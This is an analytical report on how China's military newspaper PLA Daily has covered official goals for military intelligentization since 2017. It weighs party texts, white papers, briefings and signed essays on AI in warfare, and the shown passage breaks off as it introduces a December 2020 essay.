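# How PLA Daily has covered China's official goals for military intelligentization since 2017

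## The newspaper, the Party calendar and the vocabulary of military modernization

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called on the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", which means building artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems into weapons, command, training and support. The Party has since added the term to its main goals for the military. PLA Daily prints the official statements of those goals, along with commentary in its own name, reports from units, and signed essays on what war fought with AI might look like. These texts often appear on the same page but differ greatly in authority.

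### Publisher and readers

The newspaper first appeared on 1 January 1956. It belongs to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body, chaired by Xi, that commands the PLA. According to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile by researchers who classify state media worldwide, the paper has been part of the PLA News Communication Centre since February 2018. The centre is under the CMC's Political Work Department, which handles Party, ideological and personnel work in the forces. Serving soldiers and civilian military employees write and edit the paper, and they are promoted through the military's own personnel system. No outside board or regulator can overrule the military leadership on what they print.

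When Xi visited the paper's offices in December 2015, he called it the organ of the CMC and the Party's mouthpiece in the army. *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要* (Cao, Luan and Li, 2015), a Xinhua report whose title opens with the slogan that the army's newspaper "bears the surname Party", recounts his instructions to staff. They were to publicise the decisions of the 2012 Party congress and of the plenums (full meetings of the Party's Central Committee) since then, and to explain CMC decisions clearly enough for these to take root in soldiers' minds and in the work of units. The message had hardly changed ten years later, when the CMC vice chairman Zhang Shengmin asked the paper, at its seventieth anniversary, to remain steadfast in conveying the voice of the Central Committee and the CMC (Xinhua, *Xi congratulates PLA Daily on its 70th anniversary*, 2025).

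PLA Daily's main readers are soldiers. Military rules call for a subscription in every squad, at 20.80 yuan a month in 2026, so circulation is a poor measure of how many people choose to read it. Civilians and foreign analysts can also buy a copy for 0.80 yuan or read it online. According to Lingua Sinica's *Spare Words Win Wars*, the front page mirrors that of People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee, on many or even most days. State Media Monitor estimates that in 2025 the paper ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles on Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda, or about seven a day, so a single article on AI is a very small part of its opinion coverage.

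### Which items carry authority

The 21 October front page of PLA Daily (2019) shows how the paper mixes different kinds of text. It carries a letter from Xi to the World Internet Conference, under a Xinhua dateline. Xi names AI among several fast-growing technologies and asks all countries to share in governing cyberspace. A much longer article on the same page collects enthusiastic reactions to the letter from engineers, officials and company heads. One of them, Yin Qi of the AI company Megvii, promises to help Chinese companies lead the world when the age of AI arrives. Xi's letter does not state this aim, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to him. The page also has staff reports on the defence minister's meetings with foreign guests, a story about a naval helicopter exercise, and a short signed comment by Li Jiawei on putting study to use.

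Datelines, labels and bylines allow a rough ranking, from most to least authoritative:

| Kind of item | How to recognise it | Whose position it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Official text or Xinhua report of one, printed in full | Xinhua dateline, or the name of the issuing body | The Party leadership, the CMC or the government |
| Editorial (*shelun*) | The label "editorial"; no named author | The newspaper as an institution, on major occasions |
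| Commentator article (*benbao pinglunyuan*) | The byline "commentator of this newspaper" | The newspaper as an institution, more routinely |
| Report of a Defence Ministry briefing | A spokesperson's answers to journalists | The ministry, on the question asked |
| Signed Military Forum essay | Personal names | The authors |

An official text has the authority of the body that issued it, whichever paper prints it. A Xinhua dateline shows only where a text came from, since Xinhua also publishes its own commentary, which is not binding. Editorials and commentator articles give PLA Daily's own position, so they are a good guide to what the military's political leadership wants soldiers to hear, though they rank a step below the equivalent pieces in People's Daily. The two papers work in parallel on grave matters. For example, after CMC vice chairman Zhang Youxia and Joint Staff Department chief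 Liu Zhenli were removed in January 2026, both papers carried the official explanation, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026).

Briefing reports are hard to classify. Unlike a commentator, a spokesperson speaks officially for a ministry, but usually in reply to a journalist and often in stock phrases. The full transcript is better evidence than the newspaper's shortened version.

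Ordinary news reports from units are not part of the ranking. They describe practice and are hard to check. Erickson notes in *China's Army in 2025*, a guide to a year of official Chinese reporting on the ground forces, that the articles generally name a unit's group army but omit the unit's cover number and seldom give officers' ranks.

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that signed articles by individual scholars or Party members lack the authority of commentary that a committee has produced or approved. Mattis's *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) recommends a similar test that the research organisation CNA applies to Chinese military books. Under this test, authoritative books tend to have an editorial committee and prior coordination among the relevant PLA departments, while less authoritative ones have individually named authors.

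### A page of the Military Forum

The Military Forum is the newspaper's page of signed essays on war and military theory. PLA Daily (2021) printed four essays in the Forum on page 7 of the 18 March 2021 issue. The bylines give no rank or unit. One of the page's headings translates as "contending views", and the two editors' names appear beside an address at 163.com, a commercial e-mail service.

Huang Yusen surveys intelligentization under five headings: theory, organization, personnel, weapons and the style of war. Huang writes that military theory used to trail behind practice, like Hegel's owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, but that simulation now lets theorists design a war before anyone fights it. Huang expects that forces will regroup their weapons from moment to moment as the situation changes, that intelligence will count for more than firepower, mobility or information, and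 that today's "knowledge warrior" will give way to a "super warrior". Citing Engels, Huang also insists that people, not guns, win battles. Nearly all of this is prediction, and Huang names no Chinese unit, programme, budget or deadline and cites no Party document.

The essay on precision strikes, by Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili, is more concrete. They argue that humans must decide whether, when and how to strike, and that AI can then speed up everything else. They also describe a "lone wolf" attack, in which a vehicle or squad delivers small robots to a conflict zone. The robots lie hidden, then pick a suitable time and place to approach the target and destroy it. The essay does not explain how a human would still decide when to strike in that case, which officers drafting a regulation would have to settle. Most of its examples are foreign, including the American hunt for Osama bin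 Laden and Russia's Zircon missile.

Yuan Bo's essay on the same page suggests how far such writing is from policy. Yuan says that anyone developing an operational concept should start from the Party's absolute leadership of the army and its military strategic guidelines, and should consider early how the concept could be carried into combat readiness, training and force development. A Forum essay is at most the first step in that process. Military editors still chose it, so it shows at least what an author may say in public about war and AI.

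### How a military goal becomes official

The Party holds a congress every five years. The general secretary delivers a report there, and officials then repeat its wording on defence. Between congresses the Central Committee meets in plenums, usually at least once a year, and one of these adopts proposals for the next five-year plan. The government turns the proposals into a full plan, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves the following March. The CMC draws up separate plans for the military, most of which stay secret.

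White papers, by contrast, are issued on no fixed schedule by the State Council, China's cabinet, to explain defence policy to readers at home and abroad, largely in language that the Party has already settled. Xi made his 2017 call in a congress report, the government took up the theme in its 2019 defence white paper, and a plenum in 2020 set the goal for 2027.

PLA Daily's coverage follows the Party calendar because Xi's 2015 instructions require it to. A burst of articles after a congress is therefore to be expected, whether or not anything has changed in the military.

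A phrase can become official without having a settled meaning. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of both intelligentization and informatization "remain purposefully vague". As a result, forum writers have had a great deal of room to interpret these terms.

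### Three terms, and the goals before October 2017

The helicopter story on the October 2019 front page illustrates the vocabulary. On 11 October, a naval regiment flew an anti-submarine exercise in rain and low cloud, with three helicopters searching together. The commander, Cui Ao, saw a glint among the waves, judged from experience that it might be a periscope, and found the "enemy" submarine after a careful search.

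Mechanization (*jixiehua*) means equipping forces with modern machines such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, including the helicopter in this example. Informatization (*xinxihua*) means linking forces through sensors, networks and digital command systems, such as a data link that would show one crew's sonar contact to the other two crews and a ship. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) would go further by giving part of Cui's own task to a machine, for instance software that spots the periscope among the waves and sends a drone to look.

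CSET describes the three as overlapping phases, and a single unit can be working on all of them. "Intelligentized warfare" is a broader term for the AI-centred form of war that Chinese writers expect to follow today's informatized warfare.

Just before October 2017, intelligentization was not among the PLA's headline goals. Xi's "strong-army goal", set after the 2012 congress, was to build a force that obeys the Party, can win battles and has fine conduct. *建设一支听党指挥能打胜仗作风优良的人民军队*, an official study text named after that formula, concedes that the PLA's modernization lags far behind both the country's security needs and the world's leading militaries. The timetable then in force called for the PLA to complete most of its mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020, and to complete its overall modernization by mid-century. In its May 2015 white paper, the government told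 the forces to prepare for "informationized local wars".

Chinese officials used the word *zhinenghua* to describe where weapons were heading. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the Chinese assessment was that weapons worldwide were becoming long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned. "Smart" is the official translation of *zhinenghua*, which analysts now translate as "intelligentized".

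PLA Daily's contributors had gone well beyond that. On 28 January 2016, more than a year and a half before Xi's call, Pang Hongliang announced the dawn of an "intelligentized military revolution" in the paper. Zhu Qichao and two co-authors wrote on AI and intelligentized warfare in January 2017, and Chen Yufei and Xia Wenjun followed in February. Pang's essay looks prescient because the Party later adopted the word, but a reader in 2016 could not have known which of the paper's many essays would matter.

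### How outside researchers use these writings

Analysts still read the essays partly because, according to a separate CSET study, high-level plans are poor indicators of AI development in practice and sceptics can dismiss leaders' statements as "cheap talk". The study proposes supplementing these sources with writing by officers and the defence industry.

Elsa Kania was among the first to do this at length in English. In June 2017, in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, she called the military side of China's rise in AI "relatively opaque". Kania (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then used public Chinese-language documents to reconstruct strategic thinking on AI and the uses Chinese leaders had in mind for it. Across her work, she cites PLA Daily essays alongside Xinhua reports, interviews with generals and the journal *China Military Science*.

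Weapons proved harder to study this way. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, examined systems that their makers or the PLA "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized. She traced them to existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles, and warned that their sophistication was hard to evaluate. Her sources are much better evidence of what Chinese strategists think than of what the weapons can do.

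Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (CNA, 2021) relies even more heavily on PLA Daily. It surveys 52 articles that Party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020, of which 69 per cent, or about 36, came from PLA Daily. The work is subtitled "a preliminary analysis" and presents the concept of intelligent warfare as Chinese writers describe it. This caution is justified because 36 articles over 39 months is fewer than one a month from a daily newspaper, which is enough to identify recurring ideas but too few to measure how common they are. Signed essays, however many there are, also cannot establish that the CMC has adopted those ideas.

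Later work still relies on the same kind of material. RAND (2026) used PLA publications and public statements to assess the direction and difficulties of the PLA's AI programme as of mid-2025.

*Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* covers a different subject but offers the most useful advice on handling such texts. It finds that isolated articles often lack authority, while trends over years in what commentators write can reflect shifts in official thinking. Even then, the commentators had little effect on policy towards North Korea. It also matters who is quoted. Peter Mattis complained in 2015, in a passage that Erickson has reposted, that English-language reports on the PLA cite retired officers and military academics far more often than senior commanders.

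## October 2017 to mid-2020: Xi's call and the 2019 white paper

### A clause without a date

On 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping called for military intelligentization in one clause of a wide-ranging report to the 19th Party Congress. In the official English translation, reproduced by the Washington think tank CSIS, Xi says that China will "speed up development of intelligent military, and improve combat capabilities for joint operations". The Chinese for the first part, 加快军事智能化发展, literally means "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", which describes a process rather than the type of army the translation suggests.

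In the same sentence Xi asks for new combat and support forces, realistic training, joint operations that rely on a networked information system, and the ability to fight in all domains. He does not define intelligentization, name a weapon or say who should do the work. He also gives no date, although two paragraphs earlier he sets dates for other military goals:

- By 2020, the PLA should basically achieve mechanization, make major progress in informatization and greatly improve its strategic capabilities.
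- By 2035, China should basically complete the modernization of its defence and armed forces.
- By mid-century, the PLA should be a world-class force.

The 2020 target largely repeated existing plans, but the 2035 target was new and moved the deadline for completing modernization up from mid-century. None of the three targets mentions AI, so the PLA had near-term deadlines for mechanization and informatization but none for intelligentization.

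The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 had already been more specific. Masaaki Yatsuzuka of NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (2019) that the plan called for AI to support command, military simulations and defence equipment.

### Front pages for Xi

Military newspapers covered the congress at great length, and most of the coverage was about Xi's authority. Mulvenon's *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility* describes a series on how Xi was rejuvenating the military, which PLA Daily and Xinhua journalists produced together in the two months before the congress. During and after the congress, PLA media devoted entire front pages to his pictures and words. They also promoted the "CMC chairman responsibility system", under which Xi has the final say on all significant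 military questions.

Mulvenon goes through the military part of the report, including all three dates, without mentioning intelligentization. The NIDS yearbook for the same period sums up the congress's military message as faster informatization and a world-class force by mid-century. Specialists evidently did not see the intelligentization clause as the main news.

Xinhua also focused on the dates. In a Xinhua dispatch that a Zhengzhou newspaper printed on 20 October, soldiers find the timetable inspiring, and Wei Huixiao, deputy captain of the destroyer *Zhengzhou*, praises the plan as practical and rousing. But one senior officer, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, did single out AI. Liu, who headed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, told state television on 22 October that military intelligentization was a strategic opportunity for the PLA to "overtake on the bend", a Chinese expression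 for passing a leader when the course changes.

### The first essays: foreign robots and the human role

On 1 December 2017 PLA Daily published an essay by Yang Haohui (Yang Yuhui in Yatsuzuka's spelling) on "the door to intelligentized war". According to Yatsuzuka, the essay warned that other countries were moving faster towards such war. Yang cited a 2013 American robotics roadmap, which he linked to the robotics caucus in Congress, and a 2014 Russian defence ministry plan for advanced military robots by 2025. Xi had referred only to a "new global military revolution" and had named no country. Yang added the race with America and Russia and the emphasis on robots.

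Yatsuzuka finds such references throughout Chinese writing on the subject and concludes that China was following trends set by other military powers. Some contributors to PLA Daily disliked this borrowing. In the Military Forum of 20 June 2019, Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, complained that the PLA had adopted foreign theories uncritically and produced some academic "rubbish" as a result. Hu described exercises in which the attacking brigade could find no weak point in the defenders' position. The defenders told him that losing their command post would not matter much, because battalions and smaller units did most of the fighting and could coordinate among themselves. Striking the enemy's command system, an idea taken from America's high-tech wars, therefore achieved little at that level.

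Another early essay, Zhang Fengpo's "Military intelligence must give prominence to the role of people" (translated title), appeared on the Party's news website on 29 November 2017. Xie Youlin, writing in a Taiwanese air force journal in October 2020, cites only that website for the essay, which does not establish that PLA Daily published it.

On 1 October 2019 PLA Daily also reprinted Xi's December 2014 remark that people are the decisive factor in war. Xi had gone on to say that equipment was becoming more important, and that people and equipment were now so closely integrated that valuing one meant valuing the other. A writer could use this passage to defend the soldier's role or to call for more machines. Wang Ronghui, of the army's armoured forces academy, defended the soldier's role in PLA Daily on 30 April 2019, arguing that humans would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders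 of warfare". Xi's 2017 clause leaves open how work should be divided between people and machines.

### Li Minghai's definition

Li Minghai went furthest in defining the new term. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identify him as a senior colonel and the deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at the PLA's National Defence University. Li defines intelligentized war as integrated warfare waged through an Internet of Things, a network that connects weapons, sensors and other equipment. In such a war, forces use intelligentized weapons and corresponding methods on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain covers what people perceive, think and believe.

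Yatsuzuka credits the definition to Li's PLA Daily essay of 6 November 2018, "What is driving war to become intelligent?" Two other researchers take it from Li's February 2019 article in the journal *Qianxian*. Li may well have used the definition in both.

Xi's sentence contains the network, joint operations and the general idea of fighting in all domains. Li added intelligent weapons, the cognitive domain and a theory of history. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* summarises that theory from the *Qianxian* article. According to Li, the way people produce goods determines how they fight. Farming societies fought with swords and spears, industrial societies with tanks and aircraft, and information societies with networks. Li argues that once AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the dominant means of production, intelligentized war must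 follow. On this view, the PLA can only choose whether to be ready. The theory includes no timetable, and the definition does not specify how many weapons must be intelligent before a war counts as intelligentized.

In PLA Daily on 15 January 2019, Li went further and predicted that people and machines would share decisions at first, and that a "cloud brain" would then connect dispersed units and help direct them. He thought AI might eventually make strategic decisions without human involvement if neural networks advanced far enough. Nothing in Xi's report supports that last prediction, and it is hard to reconcile with the principle that people are decisive.

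### Disagreements in the newspaper

Iida, also of NIDS, surveyed this writing up to early 2020. He cites 22 PLA Daily essays, 15 of them from 2019, and the disagreements among them are clear.

Contributors first disagreed about whether intelligentized war would break with informatized war or grow out of it. In March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the army's infantry college called intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare" and wanted mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to advance together, an idea close to the one the Party adopted in 2020. That July, Li Shijiang and two colleagues predicted another major military revolution, comparing AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Iida attributes the split to different expectations of AI. Writers who expected machines to soon match or surpass human intelligence saw a revolution, while those who expected slow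 progress saw continuity.

The choice had practical consequences. If intelligentized war is a late stage of informatized war, money spent on data links and sensors already helps prepare for it, but a revolution could make much of that equipment obsolete.

They also disagreed about command. On 18 April 2019 Yuan Yun and two co-authors divided decisions into three levels:

- In tactics, such as air, missile and network defence, AI should often have command authority because people react too slowly. Humans should still take direct command in politically sensitive or especially complex cases.
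- In campaigns, commanders could hand over part of the planning, target selection and allocation of resources.
- In strategy, humans should decide when fighting starts and ends, and should control weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

This proposal is more usable than Li Minghai's three stages, but a tactical engagement can become politically sensitive within seconds, and the software would then have to detect the change and hand control back. Iida found that most contributors wanted humans to keep making the final decisions at the higher levels, but they had not even agreed on a term for joint decisions by people and machines.

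They agreed much more about unmanned systems, which nearly all expected to lead on the battlefield. Chai Shan argued in July 2019 that a swarm of cheap drones could lose some and still complete its mission, and would cost less than air-to-ground missiles. In February 2020 Li Zhanghai and two colleagues proposed tiny drones for assassination, spying and reconnaissance, including inside buildings.

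### The white paper of 24 July 2019

PLA Daily's contributors had been discussing intelligentized war for years when the government published *China's National Defense in the New Era* in 2019. The white paper dealt with the subject briefly. In it, the government asked the PLA to integrate mechanization with informatization and repeated Xi's call to speed up military intelligentization. The 2015 edition had described war as "accelerating its evolution to informationization". The 2019 paper again described war as evolving towards its informatized form, then added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese, 初现端倪, is closer to "is showing its first signs", which puts the change slightly nearer than the English does. Xie calls the statement about intelligent warfare the first such judgement in a Chinese defence white paper.

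Informatized war therefore remained the main trend. In the white paper, the government also conceded that the PLA had not finished mechanization, urgently needed to improve its informatization, and risked falling further behind technologically. The nearest of Xi's three target dates, 2020, was barely five months away. A month before the white paper, Hu Jian had similarly written in PLA Daily that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war and that its organization and command system were still moving from mechanization to informatization. In November 2020, the Defence Ministry announced that mechanization was basically complete.

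PLA Daily returned to the theme on 5 August, within two weeks of the white paper's release. In a front-page report, Sun Qianjie wrote that the ground forces were speeding up their use of unmanned and intelligent systems. The report covered a forum in Beijing where officers and outside specialists had discussed AI. The forum met on 3 July, three weeks before the white paper was published, so the release did not prompt it.

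Later contributors to the newspaper wrote about how three unfinished processes should fit together, a question the white paper had left open. Signed essays on integrating them appeared on 12 September and 10 October, and on 14 November Wu Minwen argued that intelligentization was simply the advanced stage of informatization. The title of Li Minghai's 8 October essay, "Accelerate military intelligentization", closely follows Xi's 2017 call, which the government had repeated in the white paper.

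### Did the phrase show a consensus?

Yatsuzuka thought it did. In a commentary completed less than a month after publication, he inferred that the PLA had reached "a certain level of consensus to prepare for intelligent warfare". He added that it was unclear how far the PLA had worked out how intelligent war differs from informatized war, or how it should respond.

Yatsuzuka's other evidence is suggestive. From about January 2019, PLA Daily and other publications began to mention a "military strategic guideline for a New Era". Such guidelines set the PLA's basic approach to strategy, operations, organization and training, and the CMC keeps them secret. Yatsuzuka thought the CMC might have adopted a new one around that time, apparently with intelligent warfare in mind. He also cites Wang Peng, a deputy chief of staff in the Eastern Theatre Command, who wrote in a defence technology journal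 that forces would have to win "control of intelligence" much as they fight for control of the air or sea. Wang held a post in an operational command, so interest in the subject extended beyond the academies.

Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer and former attaché in Beijing, was less impressed by the white paper, which he thought added little about the PLA's reforms. He and Yatsuzuka could both be right, since Blasko was discussing organization and Yatsuzuka ideas about war. But a consensus to *prepare* should eventually produce new units, budgets or training rules, so Blasko's observation counts against the stronger reading that such a consensus existed. Yatsuzuka's best organizational example is the Strategic Support Force, which the white paper made responsible for testing new technology and developing "new-type combat forces". He takes these to include AI and robotic weapons,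 though the wording he quotes mentions neither.

Iida, with another year of evidence, wrote that a common view of AI's importance was still "in the process of being formed". He found no sign of new units or deployments designed for intelligentized war, and expected the PLA to concentrate for the time being on winning informatized local wars. He also mentions a study in which Asano Ryo distinguished enthusiastic theorists from more cautious practitioners. Some practical work was under way. Xie lists a state electronics company's test flight of 119 small drones in June 2017 and an AI system that beat human players in two war games later that year. But he too placed the PLA at an early stage of observation, exploration and testing.

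The white paper is good evidence that the leadership had accepted intelligentized war as a likely future, but it does little to show that the PLA had agreed on what to build for it. PLA Daily's contributors were still arguing about that well into 2020.

### How to recognise a new form of war

On 20 June 2019, five weeks before the white paper, Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi proposed a test in the Military Forum for when a new form of war exists. They thought "war design", which means imagining a future war and building forces to win it, should begin with identifying the current form of war. They listed three features that distinguish forms of war: the technology of the equipment, the organization of the forces, and the way commanders use them in operations. In their account, technology is the main sign and changes first, which leads to changes in the other two. A new form of war exists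 once all three have changed fundamentally.

The authors applied the test themselves and counted four forms of war so far, from swords and spears through firearms and mechanized war to informatized war. They wrote that recent conflicts mixed several generations but were moving overall towards an advanced stage of informatized war with increasingly obvious intelligent features. They did not add a fifth form. Iida's failure to find new units also suggests that there was no fifth form yet, since better drones alone would not meet this test.

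The test is stricter than most writing on the subject, but it does not specify how large a change must be to count as fundamental, so two officers could apply its three criteria to the same army and disagree. It also works best in hindsight. A military that waited for all three changes before preparing would be late, which may be why the test is paired with forecasting.

On the same page, Yang Yaohui (a different writer from Yang Haohui) gave a technical reason for patience. He wrote that computers could then simulate about 25,000 human neurons, while an adult brain has some 100 billion, so planners could not expect every machine to think like a person. He proposed connecting simple machines that follow a few rules, like birds in a flock, which match their neighbours' direction, avoid collisions and keep up with the group.

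### Five risks, May 2020

In 2019, PLA Daily contributors warned about misleading algorithms and the danger that leaders would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting. On 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei brought such concerns together in a short Military Forum essay, "Manage the risks of intelligentization well".

Xu and Yang began with arms racing, which they explained as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. In their view, the technology is not yet dependable, but no great power dares to fall behind, so each takes steps it knows are dangerous. They attributed this behaviour to "some countries" and did not say whether China was among them. The argument applies equally well to Xi's call to accelerate and to Yang Haohui's warning about American and Russian robots.

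The next problem was unreliability. A system that performs well in tests may still fail in war because battlefields change quickly, several AI systems working in the same place may interfere with one another, and enemies will try to break into the systems or corrupt their data.

The third risk they described was the loss of human supervision over strategic as well as tactical decisions. They imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI identifies targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins, then quickly plans precise strikes. The other side would have much less time to think and more reason to strike first, and a misjudgement by the machines could be devastating. This argument directly opposes handing strategy to AI, which Li Minghai had envisaged sixteen months earlier. It also complicates Yuan Yun's scheme, which reserves strategic decisions for leaders,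 because fast tactical systems can leave them too little time to decide.

The remaining two risks concerned cheap and widely available weapons. Low costs and casualties could make war more tempting, and an opponent might mistake an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle for an attack. Much of the technology is commercial software, which makes it harder to track than other military technology. Xu and Yang compared its spread over global networks to radioactive material scattered around the world. Despite their article's title, they proposed no treaty, testing standard or rule of command for managing these risks.

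## July to December 2020: integrated development and the 2027 goal

### Three official texts

On 30 July 2020, Xi Jinping called for faster "integrated development" of three unfinished processes: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. He was speaking at a study session of the Politburo, the small group of senior leaders who direct the Party between plenums. His call combined two instructions that the government had given separately in its 2019 white paper, to integrate mechanization with informatization and to accelerate intelligentization. Xi had already asked the forces to speed up intelligentization in 2017. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese policy, therefore overstates the novelty when it describes the 2020 call as the first time he made intelligentization a guideline for the PLA.

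The Central Committee held its Fifth Plenum from 26 to 29 October, and the communiqué was released on the last day (Xinhua, *Communique of 5th plenary session of 19th CPC Central Committee released*, 2020). The communiqué repeated the call for integrated development, as the Indian research centre CCAS reports in *China's Fifth Plenum Instructs PLA to Ensure Its Modernisation Goals Are Achieved*. It also added a deadline of 2027 for the PLA to achieve its "centenary goal". The plenum adopted a proposal for the 2021–25 five-year plan as well, and Xinhua published the proposal on 3 November. Both documents contain the 2027 goal, as Liu confirms in *Military development to promote peace* (2020), and China Daily's *Military development to safeguard peace* (2020) states that the goal had not appeared in such documents before.

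| Date | Text | Integrated development | 2027 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Xi at the Politburo study session | Yes | No |
| 29 October | Fifth Plenum communiqué | Yes | Yes |
| 3 November | Proposal for the five-year plan | Yes | Yes |

The plenum said the PLA should speed up integrated development, train harder for war, improve its "strategic ability" to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests, and ensure that it meets the centenary goal. The list does not make integrated development part of that goal or indicate how much AI the forces should have by 2027. Four weeks later, the Defence Ministry linked integrated development to the goal.

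### Ren Guoqiang's briefing

Ren Guoqiang, a spokesman for the ministry, explained the goal at a press briefing on 26 November. PLA Daily printed his answer on page 4 the next day, under a headline that also covered the recruitment of civilian staff. Three writers at Taiwanese military institutions, Chen, Liu and Chang (2021), in *The Intention, Connotation and Influence of "Goals Set for Chinese PLA Centenary" by CCP*, draw on that page for their account of what Ren said the goal requires:

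- faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization;
- faster modernization of military theory, organization, personnel and weapons;
- putting quality and efficiency first;
- raising defence strength and economic strength together.

Only the first item was new in 2020. Xi had listed the four areas of modernization in his 2017 congress report, and Chen and colleagues trace the preference for quality over numbers back to the white paper of 2000. PLA Daily also stated the fourth item in its own voice, in the third of a series of front-page commentator articles on the plenum, which said that defence strength must keep up with the level of the economy.

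Ren acknowledged that the gap between what military modernization needed and what was possible was "relatively prominent", so the forces had to put quality first and use their resources more efficiently. He was less specific about AI. In Pekingnology's translation, the ministry justified integrated development by saying that building an intelligent military system "has become a major trend in world military development" and that China should seize the initiative.

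At the same briefing, the ministry announced that "through long-term efforts" the PLA had basically achieved mechanization. The announcement came five weeks before the 2020 deadline and sixteen months after the government had admitted in the white paper that mechanization was incomplete. The ministry's sentence does not give the number of units with modern vehicles, ships or aircraft, and the word "basically" does not limit the exceptions.

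Chen and colleagues illustrate the claim with units such as heavy brigades with Type 99A tanks, amphibious forces with their own armoured vehicles, and paratroopers whose vehicles can be dropped from aircraft. These examples do not show how common such units were. Another spokesman, Wu Qian, later gave a somewhat better indication. Global Times reported him as saying that between 2016 and 2020 the PLA had scrapped its first-generation equipment, reduced the second generation and bought later types in large numbers, and that third-generation equipment now made up the bulk of the force. Wu's statement describes the age of the equipment, not how well the crews could use it.

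### What the goal leaves open

Ren's four requirements could not be used in August 2027 to judge whether the PLA had succeeded, because each sets a direction for the forces but no end point. A translators' note in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020) says that the proposal, like most such documents, sets no quantitative measures of success and leaves the details to later plans. CSIS's *China's Fifth Plenum* (2020) expected detailed targets when the legislature met the following March. According to CSET, the plan released then has relatively few numerical targets of any kind. The CMC's separate plans for the military may well contain some.

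Hung Tzu-chieh, of a Taiwanese defence research institute, notes in a commentary on the PLA's centenary that when China's leaders announced the 2027 goal, they did not clearly state what it involved or why they had set it. Hung guesses that the reasons were worsening relations with the United States and warmer ties between Washington and Taipei. Foreign officials later linked the 2027 date to Taiwan, which none of the three texts mentions in connection with the goal.

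Others offered their own interpretations of the 2027 goal. In *China's military lays out technology road map to catch up with the US*, a South China Morning Post report from November 2020, Huang writes that under the communiqué the PLA "will be transformed into a modern military force by 2027". That description is much closer to Xi's existing target for 2035. Chen and colleagues cite a Taiwanese newspaper report in which Chinese scholars expected the PLA to have certain weapons by 2027, including a third carrier group, a new submarine-launched missile and the H-20 stealth bomber. The newspaper's headline described the goal as unclear. The scholars' list can at least be checked, but it consists of large conventional platforms and nuclear forces and includes no AI system.

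In People's Daily in January 2021, Zhong Xin set out seven priority tasks for the centenary goal. AI comes under the fifth, on weapons, which asks the forces to build intelligent functions into existing and new equipment. The other six include strategy, training personnel, reforming the services and managing money better. On this reading, the goal is a general programme of military modernization in which AI has a modest place.

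On 14 December 2020 PLA Daily also published an article from the National Defence University's centre for the study of Xi's thought that described the goal's date as a useful way to unite the troops and raise morale. A goal can do this without a measurable test, perhaps more easily, because every unit can claim to be working towards it. Xi raised the goal's standing further on 30 July 2021, when he called it "the most crucial of the three steps" in military modernization. In the official English version of the speech (Xi 2023, *Meet the Centenary Goal of the Armed Forces*), he asks for firm resolve and a strong sense of urgency. In July 2026 Xi was still urging the forces to fulfil the goals for the centenary, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

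### Xu Qiliang's formula

Xu Qiliang, then a CMC vice chairman and Politburo member, gave the fullest official account of how the three processes relate. It appeared in People's Daily, not PLA Daily, on 26 November, the day of Ren's briefing. Xu recalled that the PLA had pursued mechanization since the 1950s and informatization since the 1990s. He credited Xi with a formula for the new period, with mechanization as the base, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction.

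Xu's formula adds intelligentization to an older policy. Chen and colleagues find that the policy of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, already treated mechanization as the base and informatization as the lead. Hu's government also asked the forces to develop the two together. PLA officers who had spent fifteen years building networks could therefore continue that work, now with AI as the stated goal.

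Xu also wrote in his article that intelligent military systems were still at an early stage, and that the PLA should reach a higher level of mechanization and informatization as it adopts AI. Pekingnology takes this to mean that the PLA should not wait to finish informatization before starting on AI. That seems right, but the formula is compatible with almost any budget. A naval officer could cite "base" to justify more ships, a signals officer could cite "lead" to justify better data links, and a laboratory could cite "direction" to justify its research.

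Some of this is unclear in English summaries. *Chinese general* (Zhao, 2020), published in China Daily, renders the three terms as "hardware", "information capabilities" and "intelligent technologies", and has Xu describe AI as "the pillar" of future combat power. "Pillar" suggests a supporting role, which in Xu's formula is closer to that of mechanization.

### The essay of 1 December

Five days after Xu's article, PLA Daily published an essay that tried to justify integrated development on military grounds. Pekingnology translated several passages.

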